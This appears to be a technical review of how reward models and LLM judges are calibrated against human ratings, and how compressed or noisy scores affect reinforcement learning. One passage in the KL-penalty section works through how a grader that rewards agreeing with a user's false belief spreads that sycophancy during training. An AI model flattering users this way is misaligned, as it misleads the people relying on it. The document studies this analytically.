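The standard loss keeps falling as the margin grows on a pair the model already orders correctly, from 0.018 at a margin of 4 to 0.0003 at a margin of 8. A model flexible enough to fit every training pair can therefore keep reducing the loss by inflating its scores, which makes it overconfident on new pairs. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) reports this problem in a reward model for translation quality, calls it "reward explosion", and adds a penalty on scores above 3 or below −3.

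Their loss also subtracts the gap between the two translations' human ratings from the margin before applying the sigmoid, which makes the model separate the scores further. Suppose people split 73 to 27 on a pair, and the rating gap is 1 whichever translation they prefer. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.65, compared with 1 without the subtraction, and the Bradley-Terry formula would convert the larger margin to an 84 percent preference. This loss should produce a slope below one, so such a slope isn't a sign that training went wrong.

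Tan and Monz then use a temperature to convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1. They choose the temperature that spreads the scores most evenly over that range, without fitting it to human choices. The resulting scores are useful for telling good translations apart, but they aren't preference probabilities.

Soft labels limit the margins in another way. Instead of recording that one answer won, a soft label gives a target probability t, and the loss becomes

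loss = −t × log σ(margin) − (1 − t) × log(1 − σ(margin))

For a single pair, this is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of t, which is 2.2 for a target of 90 percent.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 small reward models to see how soft labels affect margins. They used about 100,000 pairs and five training objectives (the Bradley-Terry loss and four variants). For each objective, they compared models trained on soft labels with models trained on ordinary labels, using 22,561 new pairs. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the average margin shrank to 90 percent of its size under ordinary labels when each pair had its own soft label, 83 percent when all pairs in a group shared the group's average label, and 82 percent when the labels were shuffled within groups.

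Across all five objectives, margins stayed at 89–93 percent with matched labels and fell to 78–87 percent with shared or shuffled labels. Accuracy remained within one percentage point of that of the ordinary models throughout.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Targets of 95 and 75 percent have best margins of 2.94 and 1.10, which average 2.02, while two targets of 85 percent average only 1.73. Shuffling doesn't change the average best margin, so the extra shrinkage under shuffling must come from fitting one model to all the mismatched pairs at once.

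These percentages measure the size of margins, not their calibration. Shrinking margins by 10 percent would calibrate a model whose slope was 0.9, but would leave the margins compressed in a model whose slope was already one.

### What tests of reward models have found

Most studies report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of a slope. The ECE groups predictions into bins by predicted probability and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean prediction and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Because the gaps are absolute, the ECE can't distinguish overconfidence from compression. It is 0.15 if a model predicts 88 percent and people agree 73 percent of the time, and also if the model predicts 73 percent and people agree 88 percent of the time.

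*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plotted the accuracy of reward models against the margin, alongside the curve that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, which corresponds to a slope a little above one. Accuracy was also lower on pairs in which both answers scored highly, which are the pairs that matter most once a policy is good.

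*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) found a much larger error in a related task, where models predict which of two candidates will do better and are scored against the actual results. One model, Kev-9B, had an average confidence of 89 percent and an accuracy of 54.5 percent. If all its predictions had that average confidence, its slope would be about 0.09. Temperature scaling fixed the ECE but not the accuracy, since a model that is right only slightly more than half the time can become calibrated only by lowering its confidence to near 50 percent. The paper's own model, ForeCritic, had an ECE of 0.025 before scaling and 0.016 afterward.

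Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, compared reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and one is correct. Models with lower ECE tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

This is weaker evidence about margins because of how they computed probabilities. According to their appendix, they divided each answer's score by the sum of the four scores. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, this gives the best answer a probability of 50 percent, but adding 10 to every score lowers it to 28 percent. The extension of Bradley-Terry to four answers uses exponentials of the scores and gives 71 percent in both cases. Unless the scores were already exponentials, the reported errors depend on an arbitrary constant added to every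 score.

A reward model can also appear well calibrated because its scores were rescaled before the test. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to chatbot answers, sorted into four levels of satisfaction. To test calibration, they fitted a slope and intercept to the score margins on half of a benchmark's pairs and checked the resulting probabilities on the other half. They describe the model as well calibrated, but that result applies only to the rescaled margins. The raw scores run from 1 to 4 and weren't meant as log-odds, so the fitted slope only converts units and can't show whether the scores are compressed.

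### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Developers often read its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct result. This makes it easier to test than other reward models, because developers can check the score without human judgment. They have a language model continue from the same step many times and count how often it succeeds.

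The regression predicts the log-odds of success from the log-odds of the score. The intercept now measures general optimism or pessimism, not an order effect. For example, suppose half of the continuations succeed where the score is 0.9, and a tenth succeed where it is 0.5. The slope is one and the intercept is −2.2, so the model is too optimistic but its log-odds have the right spread. With 16 continuations, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.125 when the true rate is one half. This error is in the outcome and does not bias the slope if the regression uses the counts of successes.

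*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of check with six language models on two sets of math problems. For a leading process reward model, the ECE was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, which resembles its training data, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. The errors were overwhelmingly overestimates, which accounted for 97 percent of the squared error in the worst case.

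Part of the problem is that success depends on which model continues the solution, and the process reward model doesn't have that information. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly:

score − success rate in use = (score − success rate of training model) + (success rate of training model − success rate in use)

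Here, "the training model" means the model whose continuations supplied the training labels. If the score is 0.8, and the training model succeeds 70 percent of the time but the model in use succeeds only 40 percent of the time, the total error is 0.4. Of that, 0.1 comes from the scorer and 0.3 from the change of model.

Qiao and colleagues tested the two parts separately. When the training labels and the test came from the same source, errors centered on zero for familiar problems and grew much larger for an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems. They also tested a standard process reward model on four benchmarks with images, with 16 continuations from each step, and found an average ECE of 0.26. Their method, which combines several scorers and favors the lower scores, reduced it to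 0.19.

Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling often fails here, because a single constant can't correct errors that vary with the problem and the model. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses a more flexible correction, which worked well where the original scores already ranked steps reliably.

Overestimates can reduce accuracy when developers use the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. To have a 99 percent chance of at least one correct solution, a model needs two attempts if each succeeds 90 percent of the time, but 13 if each succeeds 30 percent of the time. Park and colleagues applied this rule to a small Llama model on MATH500. The uncorrected scores were so high that the rule stopped after about one attempt per problem, and accuracy was 23 percent. Always generating 64 attempts and keeping the highest-scoring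 one gave 48 percent. With corrected scores, the rule used 64 percent as many attempts as always generating 64, and accuracy was 46 percent. All three methods used the original scores to choose among the attempts, so the difference in accuracy came from the number of attempts.

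## What studies of LLM graders have found

On essays and clinical drawings, LLM judges' scores tend to rise by less than a point for each extra point in the human rating. This response slope should be below one for any judge that misses part of what people see, so a low slope alone doesn't show excess compression. Two studies of essays also report enough to estimate the calibration slope. The estimate is below one in both, which means the judges' scores were too spread out as predictions of human marks.

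### Five judges on learner essays

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The data included 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion, so each judge had 1,548 marks to predict.

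Three of the judges were language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two were versions of a decision model called Jev. Jev Choice picks the most probable level, while Jev Score averages over the levels and rounds the result. All five received the same descriptions of the levels and no marked essays.

The study regressed each judge's level on the human label, which is the average of two human raters' ratings, rounded to a whole level. The slopes ranged from 0.29 for Jev Score to 0.44 for Gemini. Regressing one human rater's ratings on the other's gave a slope of 0.50, so Gemini seems to come close to a human rater on this measure.

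That comparison makes the judges look better than it should, as the paper points out, because a single rating is a noisier predictor than the average of two. If two raters correlate at 0.50, the reliability of one rating is 0.50 and that of their average is 0.67. A third rater with the same habits would therefore have a slope of about 0.67 on the average, or closer to 0.6 once rounding adds error. By that benchmark, the judges' scores moved between half and three-quarters as much as a human rater's would have.

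The calibration slopes lead to a different diagnosis. The study doesn't report them for these judges, but dividing the squared correlation by the response slope approximates them.

| | Correlation | Response slope | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev Score | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Jev Choice | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Gemini | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| One human rater predicting the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

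When Jev Choice scored one item two levels above another, the human marks for those items differed by only about one level on average. Shrinking its scores toward their mean would have made them better predictors of the human marks. The same is true when one human rater's marks are used to predict another's, because half the variance in a rater's marks is noise.

Pooling the six traits somewhat exaggerates the spread of Jev Choice's scores. It scored grammar about 1.5 levels too low and cohesion about 0.4 too low, and such differences between traits widen the pooled scores without making them more informative. Within single traits, its response slope averaged 0.34 and its rank correlation with the human marks averaged 0.48, which implies a calibration slope of about 0.7.

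The study's table of slopes omits the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The closest evidence is its offset from human scores at different levels of overall essay quality. This went from −0.34 of a level for the weakest essays to −0.68 for the strongest, compared with −1.02 to −1.63 for Jev Choice and −0.59 to −1.09 for Gemini. A response slope below one makes the shortfall grow as the human score rises, so the Decider's slope is probably also below one, though closer to one than Jev Choice's or Gemini's. Human scores define the quality bands, so rater error could account for part of the growth for all three models.

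### Twelve judges on school essays

Sunkavalli's audit is larger, with 12 judges and 2,377 essays. Brazilian exam practice supplied 977 of the essays, and four sets of English-language school writing supplied the other 1,400. Each judge marked its essays three times, but only 11 judges marked the English essays because the provider withdrew one model partway through. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses before collecting any marks, but the analysis of compression was exploratory.

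LLM judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, on a scale of 1,000. Sunkavalli calls these figures upper bounds, because sorting essays by an error-prone mark creates the same pattern.

These figures still allow a rough estimate of the response slope. The paper equates a 133-point drop with 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. If the marks follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 500 points apart. Over that range, the judges' marks rose by 278 points less than the human marks, or only about 225 points, which gives a slope of 0.45.

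The judges' marks typically had a correlation of about 0.51 with the human marks. A calibrated judge with that correlation would have had an even flatter slope, about 0.26 (the correlation squared), and would have raised its marks by only about 130 points between the weakest and strongest fifths. The implied calibration slope is about 0.6, similar to those for the learner essays. This figure is an average over judges, and the sample was stratified by human mark, so the slope for an ordinary pool of essays could differ.

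For the English essays, Sunkavalli used the split-rater check, sorting by one rater's mark and measuring the judges against the other's. The results differed by set:

| Essay set | Change in the judges' offset from weak to strong essays (median judge) | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | −0.72 points | 5 points |
| Set 2 | No clear pattern | |
| Set 7 | −3.28 points | 12 points |
| Set 8 | +2.04 points | 25 points |

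On sets 1 and 7, all 11 judges scored essays further below the human marks as the essays improved. As a placebo test, Sunkavalli also compared the two raters with each other and found the opposite pattern on these sets, but this was predictable because the first rater's errors helped determine which band each essay fell into.

So rater error doesn't explain the compression on sets 1 and 7, but the scores may still be no more compressed than they should be, given the judges' accuracy. Only a calibration slope, found by regressing the human ratings on the judges' scores, could show whether that is the case.

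Set 8, which consists of long narratives, allows a firmer conclusion. The median judge's marks rose more than the human marks did, so its noise-corrected response slope was above one. The product of the two slopes is a squared correlation, which can't exceed one, so the calibration slope must have been below one. The same judges' marks looked compressed on two other sets of essays but were too spread out on this one, so compression can't be a fixed property of a judge that is measured once and corrected everywhere.

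### Clock drawings

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* gives the clearest evidence of a pull toward the middle of the scale. In a common test for cognitive impairment, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study compared four language models with vision models trained on thousands of such drawings, using 597 drawings by older Americans, with about 100 at each human score.

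GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a score of 5 to only three of those 100. The same compression appeared in a separate collection of 386 drawings from Thailand.

The study also regressed predicted scores on human scores. This gives a response slope, though the study calls it a calibration slope. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the best vision model's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096. The study reports no correction for error in the human scores, but such error flattens both models' slopes by the same factor, so it can't explain why GPT-5's was lower.

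A difference of 0.049 is small, and GPT-5's lower accuracy could account for it. Errors at either end of a scale can only go toward the middle, so a model that makes more errors will make more of that kind. GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0 percent of the drawings and the vision model on 25.6 percent. The error measures in the paper imply that GPT-5 also missed the human score more often overall, on roughly 57 percent of drawings against 42 percent for the vision model. About six in ten of each model's errors therefore went toward the middle.

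GPT-5's use of the top score is also ambiguous. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5, and to 26 that people had scored 4. The paper argues that GPT-5 can award a 5 but avoids doing so when it is deserved. GPT-5 may instead be unable to detect what separates a 4 from a 5 for the human raters. The drawings it scored 5 had an average human score of at most 4.5, so its fives in this sample were too high on average, which is the reverse of what excess compression would produce.

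That average applies only to a sample with equal numbers of drawings at every human score. In a clinic where most people draw good clocks, a 5 from GPT-5 would be more trustworthy. The study used equal numbers to examine errors at the extremes, and the design works well for that.

### Severity mistaken for compression

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 25.4 percent of the individual human ratings of learner essays were a 4 or 5, but none of the five judges gave those levels more than 4.2 percent of the time. The main problem was the offset, although these percentages alone could suggest that the judges had compressed their scores into the lower half of the scale.

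Jev Choice matched the human label exactly on 13.4 percent of marks. Adding one level to each of its scores raised this to 50.4 percent, about the rate at which the two raters matched each other (51.4 percent). Adding one level was also the best whole-number shift for the other four judges. Adding a constant doesn't change the regression slope, except through scores already at the top of the scale, which can't go higher.

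Severity varies far more among LLM judges than among trained human raters. In Sunkavalli's English sets, the two human raters' average marks differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe LLM judges differed by 15 to 33 percent. Two raters will usually differ less than the extremes of 11 judges, but the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times the raters' when measured by standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison.

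Compression can also produce an offset that looks like strictness. On a three-level scale where people give most outputs the top level, a judge whose scores vary less has little room to err upward, so its average will probably fall below the human average even if it isn't strict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found negative offsets on several sets of chatbot dialogue. The paper acknowledges that they are weak evidence of strictness for this reason.

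Inflated scores can hide compression in a similar way. The two Qwen models that gave most mathematics solutions close to 10 had little room to distinguish good solutions from excellent ones. Subtracting a constant would correct their average score but not restore those distinctions.

### Judges that exaggerate differences

People also used the narrower range in cases other than the narratives in set 8. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* included 75 chatbot replies that people had rated "No", "Somewhat" or "Yes" on seven criteria. Individual raters chose "Somewhat" 26.5 percent of the time, and Luna 24.6 percent. Gemini (13.5 percent), Jev Choice (11.2 percent) and DeepSeek (10.3 percent) chose it less often, so they used the ends of the scale more than people did.

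A more extreme example is the small comparison of decompiled code described earlier, in which an LLM judge's gap between raw and cleaned-up code was 2.8 times the human rater's. But that gap is a difference between two group averages, not a slope across individual outputs. A judge that scores any cleaned-up code much higher could exaggerate the gap between the groups while barely distinguishing good outputs from bad within each.

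### Central tendency and the effect of the prompt

The most common explanation for compression in prompted judges is central tendency, which means avoiding extreme scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* suggests that language models may acquire it from training on human preferences, because people also avoid extreme ratings, but the study didn't test this.

Central tendency, the habit of avoiding both ends of a scale, can't explain the judges' scores on all three tasks. The judges avoided both ends on the clock drawings, but only the top on the learner essays. Human raters gave the essays the lowest level in 11 of 3,096 ratings, while the five judges each gave it between 30 and 376 times in half as many ratings. On the chatbot replies, most of the judges avoided the middle of the scale.

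The clock study tested two changes to the prompt. One added 30 example drawings, five for each score. With the examples, GPT-5's average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points. It gave a 5 to 52 percent of the drawings that humans had scored 5, up from 22 percent, but its accuracy on drawings that humans had scored 0 rose only from 35 to 41 percent.

The other change removed medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious. The results got worse, with an average error of 0.82 and only 5 percent of the fives correct.

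Because neither change eliminated the pattern, the study concludes that central tendency is intrinsic to these models. But the share of correct fives varied from 5 to 52 percent depending on the prompt, so GPT-5's tendency to avoid giving a 5 depended heavily on how the prompt described one. The examples may have helped just by showing the raters' threshold for a 5.

### Preferred numbers and the form of the question

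Another explanation is that judges favor certain numbers regardless of the quality of the work. None of these three studies tests this directly, for example by changing the numbers while keeping the descriptions of the levels the same. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* cites earlier work in which scores shifted with the order of the rubric and the labels for the levels.

Changing the form of the question can change which scores a judge uses. Jev Choice and Jev Score are the same model given the same descriptions, but on chatbot replies Jev Choice used the middle level for 11.2 percent of its marks and Jev Score used it for 29.1 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* applied each version's rounding rule to the other's probabilities and found that most of the difference in accuracy came from the probabilities, so rounding isn't the main reason the two versions' scores differ.

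Sunkavalli found a similar sensitivity on the Brazilian essays. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones shifted the judges' severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order of severity, but rewording the English one changed it considerably.

These results concern the average score and the use of particular score levels, so they don't show how the slope would change. But they imply that a slope measured with one prompt may not hold for another, even with the same model and essays.

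### Rating conventions the judge never saw

People who rate together often share standards that aren't in their rubric. The grammar levels for the learner essays differ mainly in words like "many", "some" and "minimal". A trained rater knows how many errors are typical of a teenage English learner. An LLM judge may instead compare the essay with native writing, especially because the prompt described level 5 as "native-like facility". It would then place most learner essays near the bottom, and perhaps closer together than the raters would.

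*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found some support for this idea. The judges matched the human marks least often on grammar and most often on cohesion, where the level descriptions name features a reader can point to, such as transitional phrases.

A comparison of two collections of chatbot dialogue supports the same conclusion. Both collections defined three levels of engagement in the same words. In one, people gave replies the top level 59.4 percent of the time, and the four main judges (all but Jev Score) scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low. In the other, people gave the top level 34.7 percent of the time, and the judges scored at most 0.31 levels too low. The human raters may have compared each reply with others in its collection, which the judges couldn't do.

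But this explanation accounts for offsets better than for slopes. Averaged over the five judges, the response slope was 0.34 for both grammar and cohesion, even though the grammar offset was much larger. Whatever the judges were missing about grammar standards lowered their marks but didn't make them less responsive than they were on cohesion.

Another difficulty is that one version of the Decider, which received the same descriptions and no examples, matched the human essay marks 51.0 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Its published list of training sources doesn't include these essays. The study also didn't test whether giving the judges the missing conventions would improve their marks, so the evidence is only observational.

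Judges and raters sometimes disagree because the judge has detected a mistake that raters missed. In one collection, raters gave the top level for factual accuracy to 50 of 120 answers, while the judge Jev Choice gave it to 12 of 118. Two of three raters called an answer entirely accurate even though it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. All five judges called it only partially accurate. A regression on these ratings would count the judges' lower score as an error, although it was better justified in this case.

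### Less random variation than people

A judge's scores can also have a narrower range because they contain less random error. Half the variance of a single human rating on the learner essays was noise. A judge that responded fully to quality without any noise would therefore have a standard deviation only 71 percent as large as a human rater's, and would look compressed in a comparison of histograms.

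LLM judges tend to give similar marks when they grade the same work again. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, variation between repeated runs of the same judge on the same essay made up 7.8 percent of the total variance in marks. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero removed between 38 and 100 percent of that variation, depending on the judge.

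On the learner essays, different judges also agreed with one another more than with human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reported average agreement of 0.38 between pairs of judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A panel of judges could therefore give an essay similar scores where people would have disagreed.

This affects how spread out the scores appear and how much disagreement they show, but it doesn't make a judge's scores less sensitive to quality, so it can't explain the low response slopes.

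### How much of the compression is excess

Limited accuracy explains the low response slopes better than any of these habits. A calibrated judge whose marks correlate with human marks at 0.5 would have a response slope of 0.25. The judges on the learner and Brazilian essays had slopes between 0.29 and 0.45, so their marks rose more with the human marks than their accuracy justified. Limited accuracy can therefore explain why their average marks on the best essays were below the human marks, without assuming that the judges avoid extreme scores.

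Excess compression remains possible for other judges and tasks. Detecting it requires a calibration slope clearly above one in a sample that wasn't selected by human rating. The clock study doesn't meet this requirement because it took equal numbers of drawings at each human score. Sunkavalli's sets 1 and 7 are the best candidates, since the compression there appeared in every judge and remained after the correction for rater error. A simple next step would be to regress the human marks on the judges' scores for those essays.

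So far, the evidence is stronger for large offsets than for excess compression. Most of it comes from essays, where human raters disagree a lot. On tasks where a judge can predict human ratings almost perfectly, little shrinkage would be warranted, so a response slope of 0.45 would indicate serious excess compression.

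## What compressed scores do to reinforcement learning

When a grader's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, halving every score doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can change how far the model being trained (the policy) moves toward that answer. The effect depends on whether the training method uses the size of the scores or only how they compare within a group.

### Training with a KL penalty

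Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy maximizes

average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities for different answers have changed, and λ is the KL coefficient. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, state the solution, which information theorists have known for decades:

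new probability = starting probability × exp(score / λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, even if that constant differs from prompt to prompt, because it multiplies every weight for a given prompt by the same factor, which Z cancels.

Graders A, B and C show how large the effect of scale can be. Suppose their scores for the starting model's answers to one prompt follow bell curves, with the same standard deviations as before and the same correlation of 0.6 with human ratings. Weighting a bell curve by exp(score / λ) leaves its spread unchanged and raises its mean by the variance divided by λ. The average human rating rises by that increase times the calibration slope.

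| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of scores | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Calibration slope | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Rise in score, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Rise in human rating, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence, λ = 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Rise in score, best of 16 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| Rise in human rating, best of 16 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Grader B produces twice the human gain of grader A, but it also moves the policy four times as far from the starting model in KL divergence. The human gain in this example is always 0.6 × √(2 × KL divergence), so all three graders produce the same gain at the same KL divergence. Lowering λ to 0.5 for grader A, or to 0.6 for grader C, gives the same human gain of 0.60 as grader B. A developer who tunes λ for each grader therefore corrects for compression even without knowing about it. If the developer replaces grader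 B with grader A and keeps the old λ, the human gain is halved.

The calibration slope also matters when scores don't follow a bell curve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when λ is large, the average of any property of the answers changes by approximately

Cov(property, score) / λ

The covariance of the human rating with the score is the numerator of both regression slopes, and the covariance of the score with itself is its variance. Dividing the change in human rating by the change in score therefore gives the calibration slope, which is the share of a reported gain that people would also see.

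By the same formula, compression slows the spread of any behavior the grader rewards, including bad behavior. Suppose a fifth of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the grader scores these answers 0.8 points higher than otherwise similar ones. With λ = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20 to 36 percent. Halving all scores limits the rise to 27 percent.

### Picking the best of several answers

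A developer can also use a grader without training the policy, by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve and n is 16, the highest score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Human ratings then rise by 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 points under all three graders, while the graders' own scores rise by 0.88, 1.77 and 1.06.

Shapira and colleagues prove that only the ranking of the answers matters in best-of-n, so offset and compression have no effect unless they create ties. Scale matters in soft best-of-n, a variant that Wang and colleagues use. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), where β is a constant that the developer sets. If two answers score 5 and 3 and β is 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 88 percent of the time. Halving both scores lowers that to 73 percent.

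### Group-normalized training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. It gives each answer an advantage, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group SD

GRPO subtracts the mean score of the answers to a prompt, which removes any offset they share, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes uniform compression. The five outputs in the first section had human ratings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and compressed scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Both sets give advantages of −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Uniform compression also doesn't change the balance between the reward and a KL penalty, if the developer adds one, because the penalty is a separate term that the scores don't affect. GRPO's results depend instead on the correlation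 between scores and human ratings among answers to the same prompt.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, only subtracted the group mean, because dividing can give a lot of weight to prompts where the only difference in reward is a measurement error. If four answers score 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, for example, dividing gives the last an advantage of 1.73.

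Without the division, halving every score halves every advantage. The effect on training may still be small if there is no KL penalty, because common optimizers such as Adam scale their updates by the recent size of the gradients.

### Ties and saturated scores

Normalization can't restore differences that rounding has removed. Suppose a grader's scores for answers to one prompt average 3.0 before it rounds them to whole numbers. If the unrounded scores have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that eight answers all get the same score is about 0.05 percent. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the chance to 5 percent, and halving it again to 0.25 raises the chance to 69 percent. When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

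In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with LLM judges. They trained two small language models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per question. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and training data, and the share of groups with identical rewards in seven of them.

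Models trained on ratings also had higher average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though its ratings agreed with the study's reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. With the weaker judge, ratings did better in three of eight. Finer scores therefore seem to help mainly when the judge can make finer distinctions.

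A judge can also produce ties by giving nearly everything the top score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a model to write plans that a second, fixed model followed when writing code. The reward was

0.5 × (code passes its tests) + 0.5 × plan score × uplift

where uplift is how much the plan raised the second model's success rate. When a purpose-built reward model scored the plans, the system solved 54.9 percent of test problems. Han and colleagues then replaced it with an off-the-shelf LLM judge that had the same rubric. The judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged plans, and the success rate fell to 51.5 percent. Rewarding only the test results, with no plan score at all, had given 52.3 percent.

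Because almost every plan score was one, the second term rewarded little besides uplift. The judge may also have ranked plans less accurately than the reward model, so saturation might not explain the whole drop.

### Noise that doesn't shrink with the scores

Multiplying a grader's scores by 0.5 shrinks its errors along with the real differences, and GRPO restores both when it divides by the standard deviation. But a grader may respond weakly to quality and still have large random errors. Errors then make up a larger share of the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change that share.

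In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in judges of travel plans for groups with conflicting wishes. They made 55 versions of each of 60 plans, changing the order or phrasing but not the content, and three judges scored them from 1 to 10. For medium- and high-quality plans serving eight people, the variance between versions of the same plan averaged 1.10, compared with 0.42 when identical text was scored repeatedly. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, yet its variance between versions of these plans was about 1.5, which repeated scoring of the same text would not have revealed.

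Zheng and colleagues also derive the chance that an advantage has the right sign. For an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group average, it is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, G is the number of answers in the group, and SNR is the variance of the true rewards divided by the variance of the errors. With G = 8, an error variance of 1.10 and true rewards that have a standard deviation of one point, the sign is right 85 percent of the time. If the judge compresses this spread to half a point but its errors stay the same size, the figure falls to 69 percent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed. Judging plans for eight people is also unusually difficult, so errors on simpler tasks may be smaller.

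A calibration slope can't detect this problem. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and a judge's score rises half a point for each point of quality, with an error variance of 0.25. The covariance between score and quality and the variance of the score are both 0.5, so the calibration slope is 1. The compression and the noise cancel in the slope, but the correlation is only 0.71.

### Low reward variance and slow training

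A grader can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of a grader's scores among the answers that the policy gives to the same prompt. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

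This applies to both the true reward and the grader's score. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises the minimum time by about 60 percent if nothing else changes.

In the main experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judgment, and its scores counted as the true reward. The experiment used each of several other reward models to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of them ranked answers exactly as the stand-in did but gave them scores that were much closer together. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate reward models. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language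 model's own answers. These correlations rest on only a handful of reward models.

The slow reward model's scores barely separated the answers that the policy was likely to write. Differences in scale don't explain the slowness, because Razin and colleagues had put all the reward models on a common scale before training. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the scores by a constant didn't change the pattern either. Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is tiny, estimates of it are mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise too.

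A test on a broad sample of outputs could therefore miss the compression that matters for reinforcement learning. A grader might score good answers far above nonsense but score two decent answers almost the same. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a grader that trains one model quickly may train another slowly.

The theorem covers policy-gradient training, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score minus any KL penalty. It assumes exact gradients, very small steps, and a policy that computes probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can even be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, but this stronger result requires a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer.

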